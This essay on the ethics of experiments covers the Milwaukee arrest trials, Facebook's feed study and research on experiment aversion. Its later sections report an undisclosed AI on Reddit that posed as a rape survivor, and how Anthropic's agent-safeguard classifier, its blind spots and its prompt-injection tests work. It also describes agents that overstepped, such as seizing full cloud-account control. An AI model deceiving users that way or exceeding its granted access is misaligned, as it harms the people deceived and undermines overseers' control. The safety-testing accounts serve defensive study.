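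For about a month, victims whose partners were arrested reported less new violence than victims whose partners were warned. By seven to nine months, the pattern had reversed. In the later interviews, 35% of victims reported new violence after an ordinary arrest, 30% after a short one and 31% after a warning, differences that could easily be due to chance. Among the men who were violent again, those who had been arrested were violent sooner, after an average of 124 days rather than 160. A data monitoring committee that looked only at the first month might have ended the warnings, even though the early benefit of arrest did not last the year.

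Sherman and colleagues had expected arrest to work better on people with more to lose. They counted the reports that officers across the city phoned in to a hotline whenever they came across a domestic battery. The rates below are reports per 100 suspects per year.

| Suspects | Ordinary arrest | Short arrest | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 50 | 48 | 60 |
| Unemployed | 75 | 84 | 52 |
| White | 27 | 49 | 52 |
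| Black | 73 | 74 | 55 |

Arrest was associated with less violence among employed suspects and considerably more among unemployed ones. The researchers calculated that in a city like Milwaukee, arresting every suspect would prevent about 2,500 acts of violence, mostly against white women, but cause about 5,400, mostly against black women.

These differences deserve less confidence than the main result. The researchers did not randomize employed and unemployed suspects separately because they feared that sorting people by such traits would cause enough controversy to end the project. Employment, race, schooling and marriage are also correlated, so nobody can tell which of them matters. The rise among unemployed suspects was mainly in the number of repeat reports. The share of men reported again was similar, at 28% after an ordinary arrest and 26% after a warning.

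The statistical test also underestimated how much the groups could differ by chance. It assumed that repeat reports were independent of one another, after allowing for suspects' recorded characteristics. With about 0.7 reports per suspect, roughly half of the suspects should then have had at least one, but only 36% did, because the reports were concentrated among fewer men.

Results from other cities make the pattern more believable. In Omaha, 19% of employed suspects had a new record of violence after an arrest, compared with 28% without one. Among unemployed suspects, the figures were 57% and 53%. In Colorado Springs, arrest clearly deterred men with more to lose, but there was only weak evidence that it made other men more violent. Across the five replications available by the early 1990s, arrest consistently reduced repeat violence among employed suspects, but among unemployed suspects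 it increased violence in some cities and had no effect in others. Maxwell, Garner and Fagan later pooled the experiments and found a small average benefit from arrest and the same split by employment.

Most people who wanted a rule from these experiments wanted one rule for everybody. The pooled result supports arrest on average, but the suspects in Milwaukee were mostly unemployed, and a police force that arrested only the employed would be punishing people for having a job. Sherman and colleagues admitted they had no answer, and thought legal philosophers had hardly considered what to do when a deserved punishment puts the victim of the crime in more danger.

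### Deaths after 23 years

In 2012 and 2013, researchers looked up the 1,125 victims from Milwaukee in state and national death records to see whether arrest had prevented or caused murders. They found no evidence of either, since only three victims had died by homicide and the rate was the same in both groups. But 91 victims had died of all causes, including about 70 of the 754 whose partners the police had arrested (9.3%) and 21 of the 371 whose partners had received a warning (5.7%). The risk of death was 64% higher in the arrest group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 163%. Taken at face value, that is one additional death for every 28 victims whose partners were arrested.

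Nearly all of the difference was among black victims, whose risk of death was 98% higher after an arrest than after a warning. Among white victims it was 9% higher, with a confidence interval from about half the risk to more than twice. The largest gap was among black victims who had jobs. Of the 125 whose partners the police arrested, 14 had died, compared with none of the 67 whose partners received a warning. The gap is that large mostly because nobody in the warned group died. After an arrest, employed black victims died at about the same rate as unemployed white victims, 11% in both groups.

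Several facts support the overall result. Officers followed the random assignment almost perfectly, deaths are hard to misreport, and the risk was higher after the longer time in custody (87% above the warning group) than after the shorter one (40%). The groups differed somewhat at the start, by chance, but adjusting for this raised the overall estimate to 85%.

There are stronger reasons for caution. The confidence interval barely excludes no effect. The researchers had not predicted the finding, and they found significant differences in four of the 22 subgroups they tested, when chance alone would produce about one. Most of the deaths were from heart disease and other illnesses, so for arrest to be the cause, a partner's few hours in custody would have to have damaged a woman's health for decades. The researchers suggested that the arrest caused lasting traumatic stress, but they had not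 measured stress, and earlier studies gave little reason to expect more of it in black victims than in white ones. They wanted colleagues to repeat the search in Charlotte, Miami and Omaha. Without that, the result is a serious warning but a poor basis for predicting what an arrest will do to any particular woman.

### Leaving people out before the draw

The researchers protected people mainly by excluding some cases from the experiment. In Milwaukee, officers excluded 854 of the 2,054 cases they encountered. In more than half of those, the suspect had already left. In 53 cases the officers judged that the victim was in imminent danger, in 46 there was a serious injury, in 13 the victim insisted on an arrest, and in 23 the officer decided against random assignment.

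The timing of these decisions mattered both ethically and scientifically. Officers in Milwaukee could exclude a frightening case before anyone opened the envelope that assigned the response, so the remaining groups stayed comparable. A Minneapolis officer who overrode the assigned response after seeing it protected the victim but damaged the comparison. Milwaukee officers could still override the envelope if something changed, as when two suspects became violent at the booking desk and police held them longer than planned. Of the 398 cases assigned a warning, only two ended in an arrest.

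An experiment that excludes the most dangerous cases cannot estimate what arrest does in them. Exclusions also depend on what an officer can see. In 13% of the randomly assigned cases, the victim had an injury for which she sought medical attention, and officers could not tell that night which men would be violent again a year later.

### Who gave permission?

In Minneapolis the police chief signed the order, and 33 of the 34 officers the researchers invited agreed to take part. The researchers did not ask the victims or the suspects. In 1986 Milwaukee's city council voted to approve random assignment. The Crime Control Institute, which ran the experiment and had Sherman as its president, also approved it through its own ethics board. Again nobody asked the victims, the suspects, or the children and neighbours who might suffer as bystanders.

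A woman cannot answer freely if she is asked, in front of the man who has just hit her, whether his arrest may be decided at random. A public vote by elected councillors is a more suitable form of permission than a police chief's signature, because the police hold their power on the public's behalf. But a vote cannot show that a particular woman would have agreed.

A victim could keep her case out of the experiment by insisting on an arrest, but this was little help if she did not know she could expect one. When interviewed, only 24% of the victims knew that the city's policy made arrest mandatory. The officers could have told every victim about the policy, away from the suspect, before calling the research office. More women would then have insisted on an arrest and the experiment would have lost cases, but the women in the warned group would at least have had the chance to object.

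### Did a warning withhold anything?

The Minneapolis experiment as a whole arguably did not withhold arrest. Officers arrested 136 of the 314 suspects, or 43%, a far larger share than American police usually did. Some officers told the researchers that they always arrested when they had grounds, and others said they never did. Under random assignment, a woman whose call would have brought an officer who always arrested could lose an arrest, but many more women gained one.

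This defence assumes that the usual practice was acceptable. Women's groups had gone to court in New York and Oakland because they thought it was not. If a city owes a woman the same protection from her husband as from a stranger, the rarity of arrest is part of the wrong and cannot justify the experiment. Under MacKay's policy equipoise, the case for the experiment would then depend on real doubt about which response protected women best. There was plenty of doubt in 1981, since nobody had followed up what happened after the police left. Sherman and Cohn found only one earlier study that claimed to test any of the alternatives, and its design was weak.

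In Milwaukee, the experiment clearly withheld something, because the city had required arrest since May 1986 and a third of the cases got only a warning. A feminist organisation told the council that the Minneapolis experiment had proved that arrest worked, and that a control arm would deny protection to women at risk. Sherman and colleagues thought the mandatory policy made their experiment *more* ethical, because random assignment could only make the police response milder than usual. They were thinking of the suspect, but his interests are opposed to the victim's, and a design that spares him an arrest may deprive her of protection.

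Lempert noted an objection that no result could answer. Someone who believes that a man who beats his wife deserves arrest has no reason to care whether arrest deters him. For that person, leaving arrest to chance denies the victim justice, even if a warning protects her better. The researchers on both sides of the publicity dispute set this objection aside and asked only how to reduce violence. That is reasonable to measure, but the victim may still have a claim to justice when it is unclear whether arrest deters.

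### Was the feminist group wrong?

Later results showed that the group was wrong to think arrest had been proven to work, and the death records may mean that the women whose partners received a warning were better off. But the people who approved the experiment did not know any of this, and nobody had predicted the deaths. Their use of a lottery should be judged by how careful it was given what they knew, not by how it turned out.

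The case for the experiment has to rest on what people knew in 1986. They had one study of 314 cases, from a city with unusually little violence and few minority residents, and its two measures disagreed about which alternatives arrest was better than. Sherman had suggested in 1984 that arrest might fail to deter people who were unemployed or on the margins of society. Milwaukee's new policy might also add 5,000 or more arrests a year, so a mistaken policy would affect many more people than the 398 cases that were randomly assigned a warning.

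The harm was also foreseeable. If arrest had worked as well as it seemed to in Minneapolis, about 35 more of the 398 warned suspects would have been violent again within six months than if they had been arrested, according to police records, or about 70 more according to victims' reports. Whoever voted for the experiment should have been prepared to defend it to the women at risk. It seems defensible, but only because there was real doubt about whether arrest worked and the officers had excluded the cases that looked most dangerous.

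Sherman's arguments for acting on the evidence and for testing it further were in tension. He and Cohn wrote that a doctor who ignored a treatment with as much evidence as arrest could face a malpractice suit, and that many doctors would think it unethical to withhold one that had passed a single trial. Yet he told the Milwaukee council that cities differ too much to assume that the Minneapolis result would hold. A police chief can consistently follow the best available evidence while testing it, but evidence weak enough to permit the test makes a weaker case for a national campaign to act on it.

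## May a company experiment on its users without asking them?

Milwaukee's council voted in public before the police randomized arrests. Internet companies experiment on far more people and rarely ask anyone outside the company first. Their usual method is the A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of its product, A or B, and compares what the two groups do. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on these tests, opens with an example in which Microsoft's search engine Bing showed some users advertisements with longer titles, which raised its revenue by about 12%.

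Few people would object to a test of titles, but many objected in 2014 when they learned that Facebook had used the same method to find out whether friends' emotions affected users' own.

### One week of the News Feed

Facebook users see their friends' posts mainly in the News Feed, where software chooses which posts to show because friends write more than anyone can read. For a week in January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University used this software to hide some posts from 689,003 people who read Facebook in English. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each time a user opened the feed, the software hid each of these posts with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user's ID number. A hidden post stayed on the friend's own page and could appear in the feed on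 another visit.

Each group had its own control arm, for which the software hid a similar share of posts at random. Separate control arms were needed because 47% of posts contained positive words and only 22% contained negative ones, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts removes about twice as much of the feed as hiding a tenth of the negative ones.

People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own posts, by about one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed by similar amounts in the opposite direction. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so hiding positive posts removed roughly one positive word for every five people. Researchers often divide the difference between groups by the usual spread among individuals and call a result of 0.2 small; the largest effects here were 0.02.

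A tiny average change does not rule out a large effect on a few people. The average would move by the same 0.02 standard deviations if 2% of a group, about 3,100 people, moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the researchers counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt. They described no screening for age or depression, whereas the Milwaukee officers left out the cases that looked most dangerous before anyone opened an envelope.

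### Who had agreed to it?

Kramer and his colleagues wrote that the experiment was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts when opening an account, and that accepting it constituted informed consent. In medicine, informed consent means that a person knows what will happen and what the risks are and can refuse. Facebook's users did not know about the experiment and could not opt out. The policy did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. One critic concluded in *Facebook puts ethics of research by private companies in spotlight*, published in The Conversation, that there had been no consent at all.

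The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the study, soon added a rare statement of concern. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), Inder Verma, the editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook's practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent". He defended the decision to publish the paper and did not retract it. Facebook and Kramer both apologised. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that one of the researchers received hundreds of emails from worried members of the public, and that the reaction surprised the researchers, the journal and the company.

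Facebook had probably broken no American law. The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with human subjects, covers research that the federal government conducts or funds, and many universities apply it to all their own research. Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) explains that the rules did not apply to Facebook because it was a private organisation spending its own money. Cornell's review board did not review the study either, because it decided that Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes and the project was therefore outside its remit. The Cornell researchers received only anonymised data, but they had helped to design the experiment and write the paper.

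The US Food and Drug Administration requires consent and outside review for most trials of drugs and medical devices, including those that companies fund. A Maryland law extends the federal rules to all research on people in the state, and two law professors at the University of Maryland, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, urged the state's attorney general to enforce it against Facebook. But Fiske and Hauser observed in *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data* that people in ordinary commercial experiments have no protection beyond user agreements, which they typically don't read.

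Even if the Common Rule had applied, it might not have required Facebook to ask its users. A review board can waive consent if a study carries minimal risk and could not practicably be done otherwise, and it can require the researchers to tell participants afterwards. The rules would probably have given Facebook's users an outside judgment of the risk before the experiment and an explanation after it, neither of which they got.

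### The A/B illusion

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks much of the anger at Facebook was mistaken. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), Meyer gave the name "A/B illusion" to the belief that randomly assigning people to A or B is worse than imposing one of them, untested, on everybody.

One of Meyer's examples concerns an employer that adds money to its staff's retirement savings. The chief executive wonders whether the annual letter about the scheme should tell employees how much colleagues of their age are saving. She may send everyone the old letter, or send everyone the new one on a hunch. Meyer argues that if both are acceptable, the chief executive may also toss a coin to decide which letter each employee gets. Nobody gets a letter that she could not have sent them anyway, and she finds out which one helps. The employees have not consented to the coin toss, but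 they would not have been asked to consent to a single letter for everybody either. Telling them about the test in advance would change how they respond and so spoil the result.

The publisher Pearson tested encouraging messages in its teaching software by showing some students one of two messages and others none, as before. The students who saw no message attempted the most problems, 212 compared with 156 and 174 in the two message groups, according to Meyer's talk *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*. People condemned the test online, and one compared the researchers to Nazis. Yet Pearson could have added a message for everyone without drawing complaints, even though this would have made the software worse.

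In the talk, Meyer limited her argument to cases where either option would be acceptable for the whole group, neither is known to be better or preferred by the people who get it, and treating people differently temporarily is fair. Her post on the *New York Times* op-ed (2015), which she wrote with the psychologist Christopher Chabris, adds that the risk must be low and that the people who bear it must be the ones who stand to gain from the answer. The last condition resembles the ban on exploitation that Miller and Brody proposed for medicine. She also supports independent review and telling participants afterwards, and she had already written that the Facebook researchers should have done both.

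Meyer thinks the Facebook study met the conditions on risk and uncertainty. Some earlier studies suggested that friends' cheerful posts make people feel worse about their own lives, others that gloomy posts depress them, and others that the feed has no effect. Only Facebook could settle the question. She thinks a company that ignored such evidence of possible harm to its users would be exploiting them.

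### Where the argument stops

The argument does not justify withholding a protection that people already have good reason to trust. A payment company may not switch off its fraud filter for every customer on a hunch, so the first condition fails, and the argument does not show that the company may switch it off for 5% of them. That would harm fewer people, but it would still need a separate justification. Meyer accepts this limit. She and her colleagues note that many ethicists would consider a trial unethical if it gave some people a treatment already known to be inferior. Her defence therefore applies in much the same cases as equipoise, and no longer applies once equipoise is lost.

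It is harder to say how strong the belief in harm must be. The cardiologists who trusted drugs to suppress extra heartbeats were confident and wrong, and a company can make the same mistake about its own filter. Testing a filter that engineers only assume works is similar to the case of the retirement letters, but testing one they have watched stop thefts for years is not.

Even if two policies are each acceptable, assigning people to them at random may be unfair, so somebody has to judge that separately. A teacher may give the whole class an easy exam or a hard one, but she may not hand out the two at random and then rank the pupils by their marks. Meyer's condition about temporary inequality rules this out.

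A lack of complaints is not good evidence that people accept a policy, because users cannot object to a change in a ranking formula that they never notice. A critic could accept Meyer's claim that imposing an untested feed on everyone is no better than testing it on some users, and conclude that both are wrong. Meyer partly agrees. She writes that if Facebook tuned its feed to swing an election, the right response would be to stop the tuning, not to measure how well it worked. The law professor Ryan Calo pointed out that companies also experiment to get more money out of their customers, which is another reason to ask who judges whether a test is harmless.

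By these standards, the Facebook study is easier to defend than its reputation suggests. Experts disagreed, the changes were small for most people, and Facebook alters its feed all the time. The study is weakest on the first condition. Few people would have minded if Facebook had shown everyone slightly fewer cheerful posts for a week, but a policy of hiding up to 90% of friends' good news on each visit would have been hard to defend to its users. Facebook had no independent reviewer, and one might well have asked for a lower limit.

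### Do people dislike experiments, or the options in them?

If Meyer is right about the illusion, people should object to a test even when they accept both of the policies in it. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues looked for this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions that prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that he prints the precautions on every doctor's badge, others that he hangs them on a poster in every treatment room, and others that he assigns patients at random to one or the other. On average, the badge scored 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but the experiment scored 2.74.

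The pattern held for self-driving cars, genetic testing and several other subjects, but not for a basic income. It also held when the options were two approved blood pressure drugs called only "drug A" and "drug B", which gave participants no reason to prefer either. Doctors, nurses and other staff at an American health system reacted much as the public did. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed people's reasons, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked for consent there either.

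In their post *Experimentation Aversion* (2019), Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn argued that the statistics could produce this pattern even if nobody disliked experiments. Suppose 30% of a host's guests cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts. If the host serves everyone a dairy dessert, 30% object, and the same is true of a peanut dessert. If the host picks between the two at random for each guest, 60% have a reason to object, even if none of them objects to the random choice itself. Meyer's team had compared the experiment's average rating with the average rating of each policy. The critics argued that it should be compared with how people rated the policy they each found *least* acceptable.

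Meyer and colleagues' published percentages show how much difference this makes. The fourth column below, calculated from the second and third, gives the share of people who would object to at least one of the two policies if disliking one had nothing to do with disliking the other.

| Subject | Object to A | Object to B | Would object to A or B | Object to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 16% | 9% | 23% | 21% |
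| Self-driving cars | 12% | 19% | 28% | 28% |
| Retirement plans | 19% | 19% | 35% | 37% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Relieving poverty | 24% | 11% | 32% | 35% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12% | 28% | 37% | 32% |
| Basic income | 21% | 19% | 36% | 22% |

For the first six subjects, about as many people object to the test as one would expect if they simply disliked one of the two policies it compares. People who dislike one policy are somewhat more likely to dislike the other, so the expected share of objectors is a little lower than if the two dislikes were unrelated. To account for this, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 99 new people to rate both policies and used the correlation between their answers to adjust the original data. After the adjustment, the test scored 3.48 on average and the worse policy 3.44, so the aversion had disappeared for all seven subjects.

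The critics could not explain the hospital checklist and blood pressure drug results this way, so they criticised the wording of the scenarios. They argued that a director who tries both a badge and a poster has two ways to save lives and denies each patient one of them without giving a reason. Similarly, a doctor who runs a trial reveals that he doesn't know which drug is better and may be breaking the law, while a doctor who simply prescribes drug A reveals neither. Meyer's team would answer that the doctor who prescribes drug A is equally ignorant and has merely kept quiet about it. That is a fair point about the doctor's ethics, but in making it the team would concede that participants may be reacting to what they learn about the doctor.

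*Critical Condition* reports six earlier studies that the same three researchers ran on corporate experiments. Participants accepted an experiment when they accepted every policy in it, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they also found the experiment unacceptable, but less so than the policy.

Meyer's team then asked each person to rate all three options, so that they could compare each person's ratings instead of group averages. Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public in 2020 and 2021 for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. They counted people as averse only if they rated the trial below both of the other options. Between 28% and 57% did, depending on the subject of the trial, while between 6% and 35% rated the trial above both. Average aversion was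 indistinguishable from zero for trials of Covid drugs and vaccines, and of rules for reopening schools. Perhaps people were more willing to accept that nobody yet knew how to treat a new disease.

A second dispute followed in 2023. Nina Mažar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis repeated one of the original studies, ran six others with altered scenarios, and published the results as *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023). In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023), Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli objected that the exact repetition had reproduced the aversion perfectly. The six altered versions had changed so many things at once, such as asking participants to judge several hospitals on six scales instead of one doctor on one, that nobody could tell which change had made the aversion disappear. They added that it still appeared on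 some of the scales, and that long descriptions may have bored participants into careless answers. This criticism is sound, but it supports only a modest conclusion, because an effect that depends on the wording of a scenario is a poor guide to how people will react to a real experiment.

Both sides can accept that some scenarios reliably produce the aversion and others don't, and that people judge an experiment harshly when they dislike something in it. Meyer and colleagues had warned that officials who expect objections may skip their experiments or run them in secret, and Mitkidis, quoted in Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, agreed that a general aversion would be a problem.

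This dispute matters less when an experiment withholds a protection. Most people would reject withholding a trusted protection from everybody, so both sides would expect them to reject an experiment that withholds it from a control group. An operator could not dismiss those objections as an illusion.

### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

University researchers can also experiment on internet users without the platform's knowledge. To test how persuasive AI is with real people, a team from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments between November 2024 and March 2025 in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts posed as, among others, a trauma counsellor, a male rape survivor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another AI model first guessed the person's age, sex, ethnicity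 and politics from their earlier posts. In one instruction, the team falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones did.

The researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Many users were furious. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands against the university and the team. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It first told the moderators that blocking publication would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the findings important, but the researchers then decided not to publish. The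 university promised stricter reviews and said researchers would consult online communities before experimenting on them.

Unlike Facebook, the team had consulted an ethics committee. In 2024 the committee called the plan exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. This outside review identified the main problems, but it failed because the advice was not binding.

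Meyer's defence does not help here, because the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, so nobody was entitled to impose them on all its users, or even on some. The researchers also had no product to improve for the people they deceived. Their best argument was that criminals and governments will use persuasive AI without asking, and that people who know they are talking to a machine respond differently. This may justify some deception, but it hardly explains why an AI needed to claim to have survived a rape. OpenAI had already studied the same question by having paid testers compare AI and human replies to old posts from the forum. That deceived nobody, though it could not show whether a reply would change the mind of the person who wrote the post.

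### Control groups and harmful content

The closest corporate parallel to withholding a protection would be a platform that excludes some users from its measures against abuse or false information. Platforms have tested new measures this way. Meyer praises Riot Games, which makes the online game *League of Legends*, for using randomised experiments to learn what reduces harassment among players. She writes that the company was unusually open about its tests but, as far as she knows, did not seek anything like informed consent.

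At Twitter, Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico tested a prompt that asked people to reconsider when they were about to post something offensive. People who got the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group that didn't. The control group lost little by missing it, and the extra tweets mostly harmed the people they insulted. But nobody on Twitter had received the prompt before the test, so nothing changed for the control group. Testing a new measure on some users first also fits Meyer's argument well, because a company that doesn't yet know whether a prompt works may reasonably go without it for a while.

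Taking away a measure that users already have is different. One experiment came close to doing this. Around the 2020 American election, Meta and a group of academics replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting Facebook users with posts in chronological order. Ranking normally pushes posts from untrustworthy sources down the feed, and without it the share of such content rose by about two-thirds, as Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023. There appears to be no confirmed public record of a platform switching off its existing removal of harmful content for a random group of users without their consent.

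Facebook has measured the effect of removing comments without using a holdout. Its software scores each comment for how likely it is to break the rules and deletes those above a threshold. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West (2023) used data on 412 million comments to compare those just above the threshold with those just below, which were almost equally bad but stayed up. In short threads, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, including by other people. The study did not change which comments the software deleted, so no user lost any protection because of it. But the method measures only the effect of deleting comments near the threshold, not the worst comments, where the protection presumably matters most.

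## How are AI agent safeguards tested now, and what has testing without them cost?

An AI company can learn much about a safeguard without switching it off for any customer. It can run the safeguard on old commands that people have already rated for danger, plant a dangerous command in a test session, or give an agent simulated tasks. Anthropic has used all three methods on auto mode, the check in its coding agent Claude Code. Testers who want to find the limits of what a model can do sometimes switch protections off instead. In 2026, several AI tests affected people who were not involved in them.

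### How auto mode checks a command

By default, Claude Code originally asked users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that people who see many of them stop paying close attention. Some users turned the requests off. In auto mode, a second AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, handles the approvals instead.

The classifier doesn't check most actions. The agent may always read and search files, because that changes nothing. It may also edit files inside the user's project folder, where the user can review and undo the changes. The classifier checks everything else, including web requests, changes outside the folder and shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system).

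The classifier works in two stages. First, the model decides whether to flag an action, without reasoning and under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the model assesses the same information again, reasoning step by step, and the action runs if this second assessment clears it. The second stage can therefore only release actions that the first stopped. This removes many needless blocks but also lets through some dangerous actions.

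The model compares each action with more than twenty rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. The rules, which users can edit, cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or servers, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not permit the agent to delete a batch of them.

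The classifier does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations because an agent can produce a persuasive excuse for a bad command, and the results because a file or web page may contain instructions that an attacker has planted to hijack the agent (prompt injection). Without this information, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found a job's number in a real list or made it up.

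### Fifty-two dangerous actions

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates from three sets of test cases. A tool call is a single action by the agent, such as running one command.

| Test set | Type of error | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Needless block | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 dangerous actions from real sessions | Miss | 6.6% | 17% |
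| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | Miss | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic called the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because the 52 actions behind it came from agents that were trying to help and overstepped. About nine of the 52 got through. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

The 52 cases are also an unusual sample, because each was included after an employee refused the action or somebody later identified it as dangerous. The set omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to recognise. Anthropic also used the 52 cases to tune the quick stage and to decide what information the classifier should receive, and error rates are usually lower on cases that shaped the design than on new ones.

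In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the conversation as giving permission. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" wants a tidier pull request (a proposed set of changes to shared code) but has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

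### People against the classifier

Anthropic considered auto mode a clear improvement for users who had turned off every check, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each command carefully. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on how carefully people read commands.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the request had changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also gave the classifier the same commands.

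The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier let through, while the classifier blocked 800 that the testers let through. Both let 110 through. Adding review by testers like these to the classifier would have provided almost no extra protection, though a careful reviewer would have provided some.

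Most flaws in the design probably couldn't account for a gap this wide, but its exact size is less certain. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they might have read less closely than a developer guarding her company's database. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the experiment provides little evidence about borderline cases such as deleting a job with a similar name. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused during the study, which matters because a check that refused everything would have scored 100%.

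The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Constant requests may have worn them down, or the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Ordinary users approve 97% of requests for single commands but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they seem willing to use their judgment on larger questions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is good advice only if they read such changes more carefully than the testers read the commands.

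The classifier stopped 794 more commands than the testers did, and 937 more than would have been stopped with no check at all. The second comparison is relevant because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval requests switched off.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published data come only from Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about agents that handle email or calendars.

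### Attacks by outside testers

Anthropic also worked with two outside companies, whose results it published itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

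Across all of Apollo's attacks, the new version of the classifier reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%. This slightly overstates the improvement, because Anthropic had used some of these attacks to develop it. Anthropic warned that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test AI agents against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs built 72 simulated situations in which planted instructions could lead an agent to leak data or commit fraud, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded while OpenAI's equivalent check, Auto-review, was on.

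Trajectory Labs also ran the agents with the checks off, and most of the difference between the two products in this test came from the models. Without a check, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 137 of 720 attempts succeeded without the check and 42 with it. Auto-review therefore prevented many more successful attacks than auto mode did, though the figures with the checks on make Anthropic's check look far better than OpenAI's.

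OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may be out of date. Whatever the current figure, a low failure rate with the protection on can mean that the protection works or that there was little to protect against, and testers can tell which only by also running the tests without it. Trajectory Labs could safely run them without it because the victims were simulated.

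The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation with no product to sell, has attacked the monitors that leading AI companies use internally. It published its early lessons in July 2026.

### What would a blocked command have done?

Error rates measure how well a safeguard recognises commands that somebody has labelled dangerous. The share of its blocks that are justified also depends on how often dangerous commands occur. If one tool call in 1,000 were dangerous, then in 100,000 calls a classifier with Anthropic's March error rates would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so about five blocks in six would be needless. If only one call in 10,000 were dangerous, 98% of blocks would be needless. Anthropic has not published the true rate of dangerous calls in either of its two accounts of auto mode.

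A justified block may still have prevented no loss, and error rates don't measure how large the loss would have been. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, Claude chose a role with full control over the company's cloud account, and auto mode blocked it. In a labelled test set, this command would count as dangerous, just like the one that would have killed processes on two thousand pods, although the likely losses are very different.

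When Anthropic compared real sessions with and without auto mode, it had a model score the harm in each from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database about 7, and irreversible harm to an entire company 10. These scores can measure the harm from actions a safeguard missed, but not the harm it prevented, because a blocked action has no consequences to grade.

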